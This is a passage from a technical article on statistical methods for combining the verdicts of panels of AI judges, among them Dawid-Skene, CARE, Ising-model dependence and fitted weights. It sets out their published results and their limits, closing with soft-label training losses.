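
The method estimates these accuracies as follows:

1. Guess the label of every item, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true, and calculate how often each judge chose A when A was better and B when B was better.
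3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that A is better on each item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

After the first round, the guesses are probabilities, so an item with a 70% chance of favouring A counts as 0.7 of an A item and 0.3 of a B item in step 2. Using separate rates for A and B allows for a judge that leans towards one verdict, such as the first answer shown.

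Agreement between judges makes this possible. Two judges with accuracies $p$ and $q$ who err independently agree at a rate of

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

Two judges who are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of items, two who are right 60% of the time agree on 52%, and one of each agree on 58%. Over a thousand items, judges 4 and 5 would stand out because they agree so often. The same votes would be equally likely if every judge were usually wrong and every correct label were reversed, so the method also has to assume that judges are mostly right. The version Sun and colleagues used does this by starting its estimate of each judge's accuracy at a random value between 0.5 and 1.

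### When judges confirm one another

Judges can also agree because they make the same mistakes. Suppose judges 1 to 3 always vote together because they all prefer the shorter reply, and they are right 60% of the time. Judges 4 and 5 are each right 90% of the time and make their errors independently. The trio wins every majority vote, so step 2 rates its members as 100% accurate. Judges 4 and 5 agree with the trio on 58% of items, so step 2 estimates their accuracy at 58%, and repeating the steps does not change any of these estimates.

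Dawid-Skene has then reversed the true ranking of the judges, and nothing in its output reveals the error. Real judges are rarely this similar, but a weaker form of the problem occurs whenever some of them share errors. Adding several versions of one model to a panel can therefore make Dawid-Skene worse than an unweighted vote.

### Difficult items, careless judges and the text itself

GLAD, from 2009, estimates how difficult each item is as well as how skilled each judge is. It may therefore attribute a 3 to 2 split to a hard pair, and lower its skill estimates for the two judges in the minority by less. MACE, from 2013, was designed to detect crowd workers who answer without reading. It treats each label as either a real judgement or a habitual answer, and estimates how often each judge answers out of habit.

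Neither method uses the text of an item. SkillAggregation processes the text with GPT-2, an early language model with only 117 million parameters. GPT-2 estimates the correct verdict, and the method combines this with estimates of each judge's skill to predict how each judge will vote. Training adjusts GPT-2 and the skill estimates until the predictions fit the actual votes. The final label combines GPT-2's estimate with the votes, each weighted by the judge's skill. One version lets a judge's skill vary with the item, so a judge can count for more on some topics than on others.

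The table shows the accuracy of this version in tests by Sun and colleagues. In HaluEval, the judges decide whether a reply contains invented information, and in TruthfulQA, whether an answer is true. The small judges had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the large ones about 70 billion.

| Test | Judges | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | SkillAggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | small | 76.2% | 76.8% | 81.1% |
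| HaluEval | large | 80.8% | 80.9% | 84.8% |
| TruthfulQA | small | 67.5% | 67.8% | 68.8% |
| TruthfulQA | large | 83.6% | 84.1% | 84.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | small | 63.9% | 64.7% | 64.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | large | 70.6% | 70.6% | 70.7% |
| Chatbot Arena, both orders | small | 66.3% | 66.5% | 66.9% |
| Chatbot Arena, both orders | large | 71.1% | 71.3% | 71.3% |

The large gain on HaluEval came partly from GPT-2 itself. Training it simply to imitate the small judges' majority vote raised accuracy to 78.8%.

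The choice of rule made little difference on human preferences. Showing each pair to the small judges in both orders improved majority vote by 2.4 points, almost five times the gain from SkillAggregation, although it doubled the number of calls. Among the large judges, Llama 3 70B alone scored 70.8% on the original order, slightly better than any way of combining all five. But a developer without reference labels wouldn't know to pick that judge. The researchers also used 250 labelled items to tune the method, so the test wasn't entirely free of labels.

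### Modelling the dependence between judges

Another approach is to estimate how much judges' votes depend on one another and adjust for it. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) uses the Ising model, which comes from physics and describes how neighbouring atoms in a magnet tend to line up. Applied to judges, the model assigns each pair a number for how strongly their votes align once the true label is fixed.

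Suppose two judges check whether answers are unsafe, and half of the answers are unsafe. Each judge flags 80% of the unsafe answers, independently of the other. Both also flag the same 20% of the safe answers, because those answers mention medication.

| Votes | Share of unsafe answers | Share of safe answers | Odds of unsafe, assuming independence | True odds of unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag it | 64% | 20% | 16 to 1 | 3.2 to 1 |
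| Only one flags it | 32% | 0% | even | certain |
| Neither flags it | 4% | 80% | 1 to 16 | 1 to 20 |

Assuming independence makes two flags look five times stronger than they are. It also treats a split vote as worthless, when in fact a split proves that the answer is unsafe, because the judges never disagree about a safe one. No set of weights on the individual votes can capture this. The rule also needs a term for each pair of judges:

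$$\log \frac{P(Y=1 \mid J)}{P(Y=0 \mid J)} = b_0 + \sum_j a_j J_j + \sum_{j<k} b_{jk} J_j J_k$$

$Y$ is 1 if the answer is unsafe, and $J_j$ is 1 if judge $j$ flags it. Each $a_j$ is the weight on judge $j$'s vote, and each $b_{jk}$ adjusts for judges $j$ and $k$ both flagging the answer. If the links between judges are the same for safe and unsafe answers, the pair terms cancel and the rule becomes a weighted vote again, with weights that account for the links.

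Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that a rule assuming judges are independent can keep getting a fixed share of labels wrong however large the panel grows, even when every judge is better than chance. In these cases, a rule with the right terms for dependence between pairs of judges makes almost no errors.

Tests of the approach used six judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. The tasks were to decide whether a passage answers a question, whether a comment is toxic and whether a summary is accurate.

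| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote, assuming independence | Same links for both labels | Different links for each label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 80% | 82% | 88% | 90% |
| Toxicity | 69% | 72% | 77% | 79% |
| Summaries | 60% | 61% | 64% | 68% |

These gains are large, and the method learned from votes alone. But the most flexible version estimates 43 numbers for six judges, and the researchers gave it between 1,000 and 3,000 items per task. They advise starting with a rule that assumes the judges are independent, and adding links between judges only if their votes remain correlated after allowing for the estimated label. A small labelled sample can then show whether the more complex rule is overfitting.

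### CARE: separating quality from shared influences

Zhao and colleagues' method, CARE, assumes that several hidden factors affect the judges' scores. One is the quality of the answer. The others are confounders, such as length or formatting, which push many judges' scores in the same direction for reasons unrelated to quality.

The method starts from a table of scores with a row for each item and a column for each judge. From this it calculates the precision matrix, the inverse of the matrix of covariances between judges. Each entry shows how closely two judges' scores are related once the scores of all the others are known. CARE then splits this matrix, $\Theta$, into two parts:

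$$\Theta = S - L$$

$S$ is mostly zeros and contains direct links between particular judges, such as two versions of the same model. $L$ contains broad patterns that a few hidden factors create across the panel. CARE searches for a split that reproduces $\Theta$ closely while keeping $S$ as empty and $L$ as simple as possible.

CARE-SVD, the version for numerical scores, next breaks $L$ into separate factors. Each judge has a loading on each factor, which measures how strongly the factor affects that judge's scores. CARE assumes the strongest factor is quality, on the theory that quality affects most judges, while a confounder is weaker or affects only a few. It then combines the scores using weights based on the loadings. If the strongest factor might not be quality, the developer can choose the factor that best matches a small set of human ratings, or one whose loadings are spread evenly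 across competent judges.

To test the idea, the researchers had ten AI judges, two human annotators and two simple programs score answers to questions. One of the programs responded to length. The table shows some of the loadings.

| Judge | Loading on "quality" | Loading on "length" |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.71 | −0.15 |
| Human annotator 1 | 0.34 | 0.08 |
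| Human annotator 2 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| Length program | 0.10 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.01 | −0.14 |

CARE separated the length program from the better judges and showed that Gemma 3 1B behaved much like the program. It also gave almost no weight to Llama 3.2 1B, whose scores had little in common with the other judges' scores. But five of the AI judges had higher loadings on "quality" than either person. The factor therefore represents what the stronger AI judges had in common, which the two people shared only partly.

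A second version, CARE-Tensor, is designed for verdicts that fall into categories. It assumes that each item is good or bad and that a confounder is present or absent, which gives four combinations. It uses $S$ to divide the judges into three groups with no direct links between the groups, then measures how the scores of three judges, one from each group, vary together. Under the method's assumptions, these three-way patterns fit only one set of factors, whereas correlations between pairs of judges can fit several equally well.

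### Where CARE gains and where it fails

The panels had 11 to 20 judges, all small models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. On six datasets with numerical scores, CARE-SVD had a lower average error than every other rule tested. The largest reduction compared with majority vote was 26.8%, on UltraFeedback. But majority vote is a poor rule for numerical scores because it ignores how far apart the scores are. Compared with the plain mean, the reduction there was 9%. The reference scores in UltraFeedback come largely from GPT-4, so that test mostly measured agreement with another AI judge.

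Results were more mixed on six datasets where the judges chose between two labels. CivilComments contains online comments that people rated for toxicity. The two PKU datasets record which of two answers people found better overall or safer, and SHP (Stanford Human Preferences) also records choices between answers.

| Rule | Chatbot Arena | CivilComments | PKU, better | PKU, safer | SHP | Summaries |
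|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 51.7% | 69.1% | 70.1% | 69.8% | 62.6% | 60.0% |
| Mean score | 55.1% | 69.0% | 72.6% | 71.7% | 63.4% | 68.3% |
| Dawid-Skene | 54.6% | 73.5% | 55.1% | 54.8% | 61.2% | 70.5% |
| GLAD | 51.0% | 69.5% | 69.7% | 67.1% | 64.4% | 71.8% |
| MACE | 55.0% | 73.2% | 73.4% | 73.5% | 58.0% | 70.6% |
| CARE-SVD | 58.0% | 77.8% | 69.1% | 69.0% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
| CARE-Tensor | 56.4% | 74.9% | 77.9% | 73.1% | 69.5% | 81.4% |

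Dawid-Skene scored 15 points below majority vote on both PKU datasets. Zhao and colleagues don't explain why, but errors shared by related models could be the cause, since the pool of judges included several sizes of Llama, Qwen and Gemma. CARE-SVD was 8 points worse than majority vote on SHP and slightly worse on the PKU datasets. CARE-Tensor beat both majority vote and the mean on all six datasets, so it looks like the safer choice for verdicts.

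CARE also depends on quality being the strongest factor. In a simulation where a confounder affected most of the scores more than quality did, CARE-SVD became no better than guessing as the confounder grew stronger. CARE-Tensor stayed accurate, but the researchers specified how to group the judges and used a few labelled items to identify the good state.

Outside the simulations, the researchers set aside 15% of each dataset to choose CARE's settings, which is 750 reference labels for the datasets with 5,000 items. A developer without reference labels would have to guess the settings, and one with 750 could use them to fit the judges' weights directly.

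CARE was less easily misled than simpler rules. Adding emojis or decorative formatting to answers changed the judges' mean score by 0.51 points out of ten and CARE's score by 0.38. When a wrong answer consisted only of the empty opening "Thought process:", majority vote accepted it 67% of the time and CARE-Tensor never did. CARE-Tensor still accepted another empty opening, "Solution", 37% of the time.

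### Why some studies find large gains and others almost none

These gains seem to conflict with Kohli's finding that better vote-counting closed at most 11% of the gap between a correlated panel and an independent one. Part of the conflict comes from how each study expresses its results. On MNLI, the gap was 22 points, so 11% of it is about 2.4 points, similar to the 1 to 3 points that Balasubramanian and colleagues gained from a weighted vote that assumed independence.

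The quality of the judges also affects how much a rule can gain. CARE's panels mixed fairly capable models with some that were almost useless, so a rule could gain a lot by ignoring the worst ones. Kohli's panel included much stronger models, so there were fewer bad judges to ignore. Sun and colleagues' results fit this explanation, because SkillAggregation gained less over majority vote with large judges than with small ones on all three tests.

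It can't explain the gains of 8 to 10 points that Balasubramanian and colleagues got with stronger judges. Their tasks had only two labels, and their method could learn which patterns of votes usually meant a shared mistake. Kohli's language-inference questions had three labels and often divided people, so a method had more to estimate from less reliable references. Kohli's 11% also excludes the one method that used the correlations between judges.

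Most of these comparisons also leave out the best single judge. A majority vote is easy to beat if weak judges make it less accurate. CARE's best result on Chatbot Arena was 58.0%, while Llama 3 8B alone reached 64.7% in tests by Sun and colleagues. The two studies used different comparisons and prompts, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a developer might gain more from one better judge than from a better rule for combining labels.

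No rule for combining labels can recover information that none of the judges provided. Mueller (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, had up to eight AI models from different families review 1,404 papers submitted to machine-learning conferences. Together, the eight scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, and missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that people had raised. Mueller tried six remedies, including more varied models and instructions discouraging conformity. None both made the judges independent and improved the panel's scores.

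All these tests measured how well the combined labels matched reference labels. None of them involved training a language model on the combined labels, so a more accurate rule may not produce a better model.

### What "latent quality" means without a correct answer

Dawid-Skene and the methods that followed it assume that each item has a hidden true label or quality, and they estimate the one that best explains the votes. They produce an estimate even if no true label or quality exists. For the replies to the grieving user, that estimate would reflect whatever standard most of the panel shares.

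Suppose all five judges agree on four pairs in five. On the rest, judges 1 to 3 always prefer the reply that makes room for the user to talk, and judges 4 and 5 always prefer the one with advice. Starting from majority vote, Dawid-Skene would rate judges 1 to 3 as perfect and judges 4 and 5 as right 80% of the time. Even if the developer caps the top accuracy at 99%, a 3 to 2 vote for reply A gives odds of

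$$\frac{(0.99/0.01)^3}{(0.8/0.2)^2} \approx 60{,}600$$

The method then gives A a probability close to 1, although two of the five judges, 4 and 5, would choose B every time. It treats their lasting difference in taste as a mistake. A developer who used this probability as a soft label would train on it instead of the vote share of 0.6.

CARE has a similar problem identifying confounders, because a bias and a defensible standard can produce the same scores. If most judges reward advice, CARE may treat advice as quality and warmth as the confounder, then give less weight to the judges who value warmth. Choosing the factor that matches human ratings solves this only if the raters share the standard the developer wants.

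The strongest factor may also be little more than a general impression. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) examined AI judges that scored answers on several criteria in a popular benchmark, and reports correlations above 0.93 between the factors behind most of the criteria. When judges barely separate one quality from another, their scores contain little information that a method like CARE can use.

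Giving correlated judges less weight is also risky on contested items. *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026) recommends it to make a panel reflect a true diversity of perspectives. This is sensible if the judges agree because they were trained on similar data. But if three judges agree because they reflect a view that 60% of users hold, giving them less weight makes the panel less representative.

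Even reference labels are a less reliable standard when people disagree. Each comparison in Chatbot Arena has one user's vote. If users split 60 to 40 on every pair, a rule that always picked the majority's favourite would match only 60% of those votes. Some of the remaining error in these tests may therefore come from disagreement that no rule could remove.

A developer can combine labels differently for different questions about the same answer. Dawid-Skene, or a method that accounts for errors judges share, suits questions of fact. For questions of taste, the plain vote share is easier to defend, once the developer has removed careless judges.

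## Fitting the combination to human labels

Once people have labelled some of the items, a developer can look for the judge weights that best reproduce those labels, rather than guessing which judges to trust from how often they agree with each other. The weights then reflect the taste of the people who labelled the items.

Suppose one AI judge scores the two replies to the grieving user for warmth and another scores them for usefulness, both out of ten. Reply A gets 9 for warmth and 4 for usefulness, and reply B gets 6 and 8.

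| Weight on warmth | Weight on usefulness | Combined score of A | Combined score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 7.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 7.5 | 6.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 5.5 | 7.4 |

Labels from people who think a first reply should make room for the user to talk would lead to weights like those in the second row, while labels from people who think it should give her practical help would lead to weights like those in the third. The AI judges and their scores are the same in every row.

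### How to fit and test the weights

The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect people's labels and every judge's scores for the same sample of items.
2. Set aside part of the sample, often a fifth or a quarter, for testing. Pairs that share a prompt should stay together, so that the test items are really new.
3. Fit a simple model to the remaining items.
4. On the test items, compare the model with the plain mean and with the judge that did best on the items used for fitting.

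The last step is essential because a fitted model nearly always beats the mean on the items it was fitted to. For pairs of answers, the usual simple model is logistic regression:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_k w_k\,\big(s_k(A) - s_k(B)\big)\Big)$$

Here $s_k$ is the score from judge $k$, $w_k$ is that judge's weight, and $b$ accounts for any bias towards whichever answer comes first. When $b$ is zero, this is the Bradley-Terry formula with a weighted sum of the judges' scores as the score of each answer. If the reference labels are scores rather than choices, linear regression can be used to fit the weights.

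### A test with simulated people

Sprejer and colleagues followed this procedure with ten AI judges and 2,000 answers from UltraFeedback. Each judge scored answers from 0 to 4 using a rubric for one quality, such as truthfulness, harmlessness, clarity or creativity.

To create reference labels, the researchers wrote 14 personas, including a child, a student, a professor and a CEO, and had an AI model score answers as each of them would. Each answer's reference score came from one persona chosen at random. The researchers fitted their models on 80% of the data and tested them on the rest.

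The table shows the share of the variation in the reference scores that each method explained. A share of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means predictions no better than always guessing the average score.

| Method | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 0.353 |
| Plain mean of the ten judges | 0.498 |
| Linear regression | 0.544 |
| Generalised additive model | 0.575 |
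| Small neural network | 0.578 |

The generalised additive model applies a curve to each judge's score instead of a fixed weight, then adds up the ten results. This means a one-point difference at the bottom of the truthfulness scale can count for more than a one-point difference at the top. The neural network's output can also depend on particular combinations of scores, but this hardly helped.

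The gain over the mean, from 0.498 to 0.578, reduces the typical error by only about 8%. The linear regression seems to have just stretched and shifted the mean to fit the personas' scale. If so, that adjustment accounts for more than half of the gain, and it would be useless for preference labels because it can't change which of two answers has the higher score.

The weak result for the best single judge also does not show that a panel beats one good judge. Each judge assessed only one quality, and the comparison did not include a strong judge that assessed everything at once.

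The fitted curves give some idea of what the simulated raters valued. Truthfulness, instruction-following, clarity, conciseness and logical consistency ranked highest in 20 repeated fits, while harmlessness, honesty and explanatory depth ranked lowest. A low rank may mean only that a quality varied little in the sample. If few of the 2,000 answers were dangerous, for example, the harmlessness judge's scores would have helped little in predicting the ratings, but dropping that judge could still be a mistake if users later asked about medication.

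The researchers also varied the reference scores to see what was limiting the results:

| Source of the reference scores | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|
| One random persona per answer | 0.575 |
| GPT-4's original scores in UltraFeedback | 0.625 |
| The child persona only | 0.442 |
| The student persona only | 0.693 |
| Average of all 14 personas | 0.695 |

When the personas disagree and the model can't tell which of them gave a score, it can at best predict their average. Using that average as the reference removes the disagreement, so the model's own score rises to 0.695, but the model is no better at predicting what a particular persona wants. Reporting only the 0.695 would hide how poorly the same ten judges predicted the child's scores.

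In the robustness tests, the fitted models still explained more than half of the variance when 30% of the personas made random errors. The models learn consistent faults, such as a persona scoring too harshly, as if they were preferences, and they explained less than 40% of the variance when 50% of the personas had such a fault.

Faults in the judges were easier to correct. When the researchers distorted the judges' scales, for example by making them too harsh, the share explained by the plain mean fell by up to 40%. The fitted models stayed fairly stable because they can learn that a harsh judge's 2 is equivalent to another judge's 3. These distortions kept each judge's ranking of the answers intact, so the test doesn't cover judges that start preferring worse answers.

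The main limitation is that the "human" preferences came from an AI model rather than people. That model may have the same biases and errors as the AI judges used to predict its preferences. Sprejer and colleagues acknowledge this circularity and did not check the personas against human labels.

Real people can be much harder to predict. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) adjusted AI judges' scores to match workers' ratings of AI responses to occupational tasks. The adjustment almost eliminated the average error, but so did guessing the same number every time. At best, the adjusted scores explained 8.5% of the variance in individual workers' ratings. The tasks and judges differed, so the figure isn't directly comparable with 0.578, but it is a reason to doubt that Sprejer and colleagues' result would hold for human raters.

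### Refitting the priorities of one judge

A developer can also use reference labels to change how a single judge weighs qualities. In an example from Cao and colleagues, a user asks whether 1 + 1 makes 11. One reply gives the right sum but treats the 11 as a joke, and the other explains the difference between adding numbers and writing them side by side. Of 21 AI judges, 19 found the first reply funnier and 18 found the second more rigorous. Seven human raters agreed completely on the qualities they compared, but two raters chose the same overall winner only 60% of the time.

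The researchers looked for this pattern in 11,524 pairs on which at least a third of the judges chose the less popular answer. On these pairs, two judges agreed on the winner 49.8% of the time and on separate qualities, such as humour or rigour, 84.3% of the time.

The first figure is low because the researchers deliberately selected pairs that divided the judges. The second overstates agreement because it includes only comparisons in which each judge gave the same verdict in both orders, which happened in 18.7% of cases. Without this filter, agreement on qualities between judges who chose different winners falls from 85.9% to 69.5% across the full collection. Judges seem to share many perceptions, but less completely than the headline figures suggest.

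If judges detect similar qualities but weight them differently, changing the weights should bring a judge's preferences closer to those of the people it is meant to imitate. Cao and colleagues recorded each of 87 qualities as +1 if the first answer had more of it, −1 if the second did, and 0 if the judge gave no consistent verdict. They then used logistic regression to find the weights that best predicted the reference labels in each of 17 datasets, without changing the AI model itself.

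On held-out pairs, average agreement with the reference labels rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and each of the 21 judges improved on average. Much of the gain came from RM-Bench, where the researchers had used only pairs with a plain correct answer and a more elaborate wrong one. The regression could learn to choose the plain answer, and agreement there rose from 65% to 94%. The average gain was 3.99 points without RM-Bench and 4.98 points on the 11 datasets that recorded preferences.

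Refitting lowered the judges' average accuracy by 2.35 points on JudgeBench, a set of difficult questions that mostly have right answers. Kimi K3, the strongest judge, dropped from 93.5% to 80.5%. On such questions, a weighted sum of qualities is less reliable than working out the answer.

The next table shows how many labels the method needed. Each label budget applies to a single dataset. The last column shows the result of fine-tuning the judge itself on the same 256 labels.

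| Judge | No labels | 32 labels | 128 labels | 256 labels | Fine-tuned on 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.8% | 66.0% | 66.7% | 67.8% | 65.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.7% | 67.2% | 68.2% | 70.8% | 66.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.8% | 70.0% | 71.9% | 72.5% | 71.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66.9% | 66.7% | 69.0% | 70.2% | 64.8% |

With 32 labels, two of the four judges did slightly worse than with none, but all four improved with 128. In a separate test on three datasets, the gains levelled off after 128 to 256 labels. With all the training labels, typically about 2,000 per dataset, fine-tuning overtook refitting on three of the four judges.

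Besides labels, the method needs 174 calls per pair, because it asks about 87 qualities in both orders. Using only the six qualities with the largest weights kept 70% to 87% of the gain and would take 12 calls, but the researchers needed the full set of labels to pick those six.

The weights also show what the reference labels reward. More verbose answers tended to win in Nectar, a dataset labelled by AI, and to lose in PPE Best-of-K, which includes comparisons based on correctness. A developer who fitted a judge to Nectar would probably teach it to reward verbosity, and could see this in the weights before training a model on the judge's labels.

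### Weighting judges by skill and shared error

Weights across a panel should depend on how much judges duplicate each other as well as on how accurate they are. Wang (2026), in *JudgeFolio*, treats this as an investment problem. An investor who wants steady returns avoids putting everything into shares that fall together. Here each judge is a share, and its return on an item is 1 if the judge is right and 0 if it is wrong, minus the rate expected from guessing. The method chooses weights that maximise the Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by its standard deviation:

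$$\frac{\sum_j w_j \mu_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j \sum_k w_j w_k \sigma_{jk}}}$$

$\mu_j$ is the average return of judge $j$, and $\sigma_{jk}$ is the covariance between the returns of judges $j$ and $k$. The denominator grows when judges make the same mistakes.

For example, suppose the five judges are checking a fact. Judges 1 to 3 are each right 75% of the time, and their errors have a correlation of 0.9. Judges 4 and 5 are each right 70% of the time and err independently.

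| | Judges 1, 2 and 3 (each) | Judges 4 and 5 (each) | Winner if 1, 2 and 3 choose A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 20% | 20% | A |
| Ignoring shared error | 22.6% | 16.1% | A |
| Counting shared error | 14.3% | 28.6% | B |

The three similar judges are worth little more than one, so the two less accurate judges rightly outvote them.

Estimating these quantities from a few labels is difficult because 30 judges have 435 pairwise correlations. Wang therefore starts with estimates from earlier tasks and relies on them less as new labels arrive. The starting estimate for correlation is a single average. The starting estimate for skill excludes the part of a judge's past accuracy that is explained by its agreement with the majority.

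Wang used 30 leading AI models as judges, drew the starting estimates from 197 tasks and tested the method on 35 others. Both the full method and a simplified version had a higher median Sharpe ratio than equal weights, the best single judge and Dawid-Skene at all 19 label counts. The closest competitor was the one-coin model, which estimates a single accuracy for each judge. The simplified version was significantly better than this model at 17 of the 19 label counts, but the full method was significantly better at only five.

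| Labelled items | Result |
|---|---|
| 5, 10 or 20 | The simplified version matches the one-coin model with 38% to 43% fewer labels |
| Up to 50 | The full and simplified versions perform about equally well |
| 100 | The full method makes 11.5% fewer errors than equal weights |
| 200 or more | The full method is significantly better than the simplified version |

The 11.5% reduction is relative, so an error rate of 20% would fall to about 17.7%. It can still matter when the labels are used to compare models. With 100 labelled items, the resulting ranking of models had a correlation of 0.639 with the true ranking, compared with 0.310 for equal weights.

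Kohli had earlier tried a similar portfolio rule on nine judges and got unstable results. Wang's use of past tasks is a sensible response, but developers need labelled data from other tasks for the same judges.

The method also assumes that each item has a right answer. It would therefore penalise a judge who applies a minority standard on contested items, as selecting judges by accuracy does.

### When equal weights are safer

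With few labels, a fitted rule can give too much weight to a judge that did well by chance. If two judges are right 70% and 75% of the time and err independently, the weaker one will score higher about a quarter of the time on 50 labelled items, but less than 1% of the time on 1,000. When the judges are about equally good, learning their weights offers little benefit and some risk of getting them wrong.

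More flexible rules need more labels. A developer could, for example, record how often people preferred answer A for each pattern of verdicts. Seven judges choosing between A and B can produce 128 patterns, so 100 labels would leave at least 28 of them with no data. Allowing ties would raise the number of patterns to 2,187.

*A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) compared such tables with simpler rules that adjust the average score or give each judge a weight. The comparison used seven judges, four benchmarks and five label budgets. The simpler rules had lower error in 16 of the 20 combinations of benchmark and budget, and the difference was statistically clear in 11.

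The table was the most accurate method on data that the researchers constructed so that the right label depended on a particular combination of six judges' verdicts. Its squared error fell from 0.224 to 0.061 once the labels covered all the combinations. Real judges' verdicts rarely seem to interact so strongly.

Zhu and colleagues also point out that developers need separate labels for choosing the judges, fitting the rule, and deciding which of several fitted rules to use. Someone who tries 42 rules on the same small validation set will probably pick one that did well partly by luck, so they should keep another set for the final test. Zhu and colleagues suggest moving to a more complex rule only if it clearly improves validation results and most of the patterns it relies on have appeared in the labelled data.

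Instead of using equal weights, a cautious developer can penalise large differences between weights, so that the rule departs from the plain mean only when the labels strongly support it. Prior knowledge about judges' error rates can also help. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), limiting the estimates to plausible error rates made them more stable but added a small bias, and helped most when human labels were scarce.

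Discarding the weaker judges is another way to simplify a panel, but whether it helps depends on the rule that combines the labels. When Kohli removed each of the nine judges in turn, the plain majority vote became more accurate in six cases, by 0.5 to 1.3 points. A fitted rule can give a weak judge a small weight and still use what it adds. Li (2026) fitted both full panels and panels of the most accurate judges to labelled data, and the full panels gave better probabilities on four benchmarks. On RewardBench 2, the average loss was 0.006 for all the judges and 0.013 for the best five, though both losses are so close to zero that there was little room for improvement.

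The choice of items to label can matter more than their number. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) used small programs to grade how relevant passages were to a search. Sixteen human labels per topic raised agreement with human assessors by 0.096 to 0.166 on Krippendorff's alpha, and more than half of that gain came from the first four labels, one for each grade. Labelling the top three search results instead left agreement almost unchanged. When a panel of judges is unanimous, any positive weights give the same winner, so the pairs that divide the judges are probably the most useful for fitting. The test set should still resemble the full range of items.

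Mistakes in the reference labels also distort the weights. If a judge is right 90% of the time and the human annotator 80%, and they err independently on a two-way choice, they will agree on only 74% of items. A judge that makes the same mistakes as the annotator will agree more often and get a higher weight. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how to correct for an annotator's errors, but only if the developer knows the annotator's error rates and the judge's mistakes are independent of the annotator's.

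### Combining a few human labels with many AI labels

So far, the aim has been a better label for each item. A developer may also want to know how different groups of people would judge a whole collection, for instance how offensive older and younger users would find a model's jokes. AI labels for every item are cheap but may be biased, and human labels are accurate but few. In its simplest form, the estimate for group $g$ combines them like this:

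$$\hat\theta_g = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \hat H_i + \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{\substack{i \in g \\ \text{labelled}}} \frac{H_i - \hat H_i}{\pi_i}$$

Here $\hat H_i$ is the AI's rating, $H_i$ is the rating from a person in the group, and $n_g$ is the number of ratings the group would give if its members rated everything. The first term is the average AI rating. The second estimates how far that average is from the average human rating. Dividing by $\pi_i$, the probability of collecting that human rating, prevents groups or items with more human ratings from counting too much. If the AI's average is 2.5 and people's ratings are on average 0.6 lower, the estimate is 1.9.

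In *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026) use this approach to estimate a separate average for each group. They start with some randomly chosen human ratings and train a model to predict the AI's error from the rater's age, gender and education. They then collect more ratings from the groups where they expect the AI to do worst, updating the predictions after each batch.

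They tested this on 1,000 human ratings of politeness in emails and 1,000 of offensiveness in Reddit comments, with GPT-5.2 as the AI judge. People over 50 were the hardest age group to predict. The table shows the error in the estimated group averages, in percentage points.

| Method | Politeness, all age groups | Politeness, over 50 | Offensiveness, all age groups | Offensiveness, over 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
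| AI only, with a few examples | 7.5 | 16.3 | 14.2 | over 24 |
| AI plus randomly chosen human ratings | 6.4 | 13.6 | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| AI plus targeted human ratings | 7.1 | 11.2 | 6.0 | 5.2 |

Adding human ratings greatly improved the offensiveness estimates. Targeting improved the estimates for the over-50s but made the average across age groups worse, especially for offensiveness, where the over-50s gained 0.4 points and the average lost 2.2. Random sampling is therefore the better default unless the developer particularly needs an accurate estimate for a group that the AI represents badly.

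Asking GPT-5.2 to answer as a member of each group was not an adequate substitute for the human ratings. The model's estimate of how offensive people over 50 would find the comments was off by 28.4 points. This is another reason to be cautious about the simulated personas in Sprejer and colleagues' experiment.

Adding AI labels does not always help. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, where the judges barely predicted individual ratings, combining their scores with a small human sample was no more precise on average than using the human sample alone. Corrections can work better when each answer is either right or wrong. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from AICET at the National University of Singapore, describes a correction for AI judges that check feedback on faulty computer programs. The correction cut the largest error to 1.2%, half that of the best panel, but the human labels took about 200 hours.

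Mehrotra and colleagues' method produces averages for groups, not training labels for individual pairs. A developer could use it to find out whether a panel's labels suit one group much better than another, then collect enough labels from the neglected group to fit separate weights for it.

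## Keeping disagreement in the training target

Many rules for combining labels can produce a probability as well as a winner. If the probability for reply A is 0.6, a developer can round it up to a win for A or train on the 0.6. Training on the 0.6 preserves how closely the panel split, but not which judges took which side. Preserving who took which side requires much more data and a model of each judge or group of judges.

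### Putting the vote share into the loss

Both the reward-model loss and the DPO loss depend on A's lead, which is its score minus B's score. Write $\Delta$ for the lead and $p$ for A's vote share. The soft-label loss for the pair is

$$\mathcal{L}(\Delta) = -\big[\,p \log \sigma(\Delta) + (1-p)\log \sigma(-\Delta)\,\big]$$

This is a weighted average of the loss from a verdict for A and the loss from a verdict for B. When $p$ is 1, it becomes the ordinary loss. Training moves the lead in whichever direction lowers the loss, which depends on the slope:

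$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\Delta} = \sigma(\Delta) - p$$

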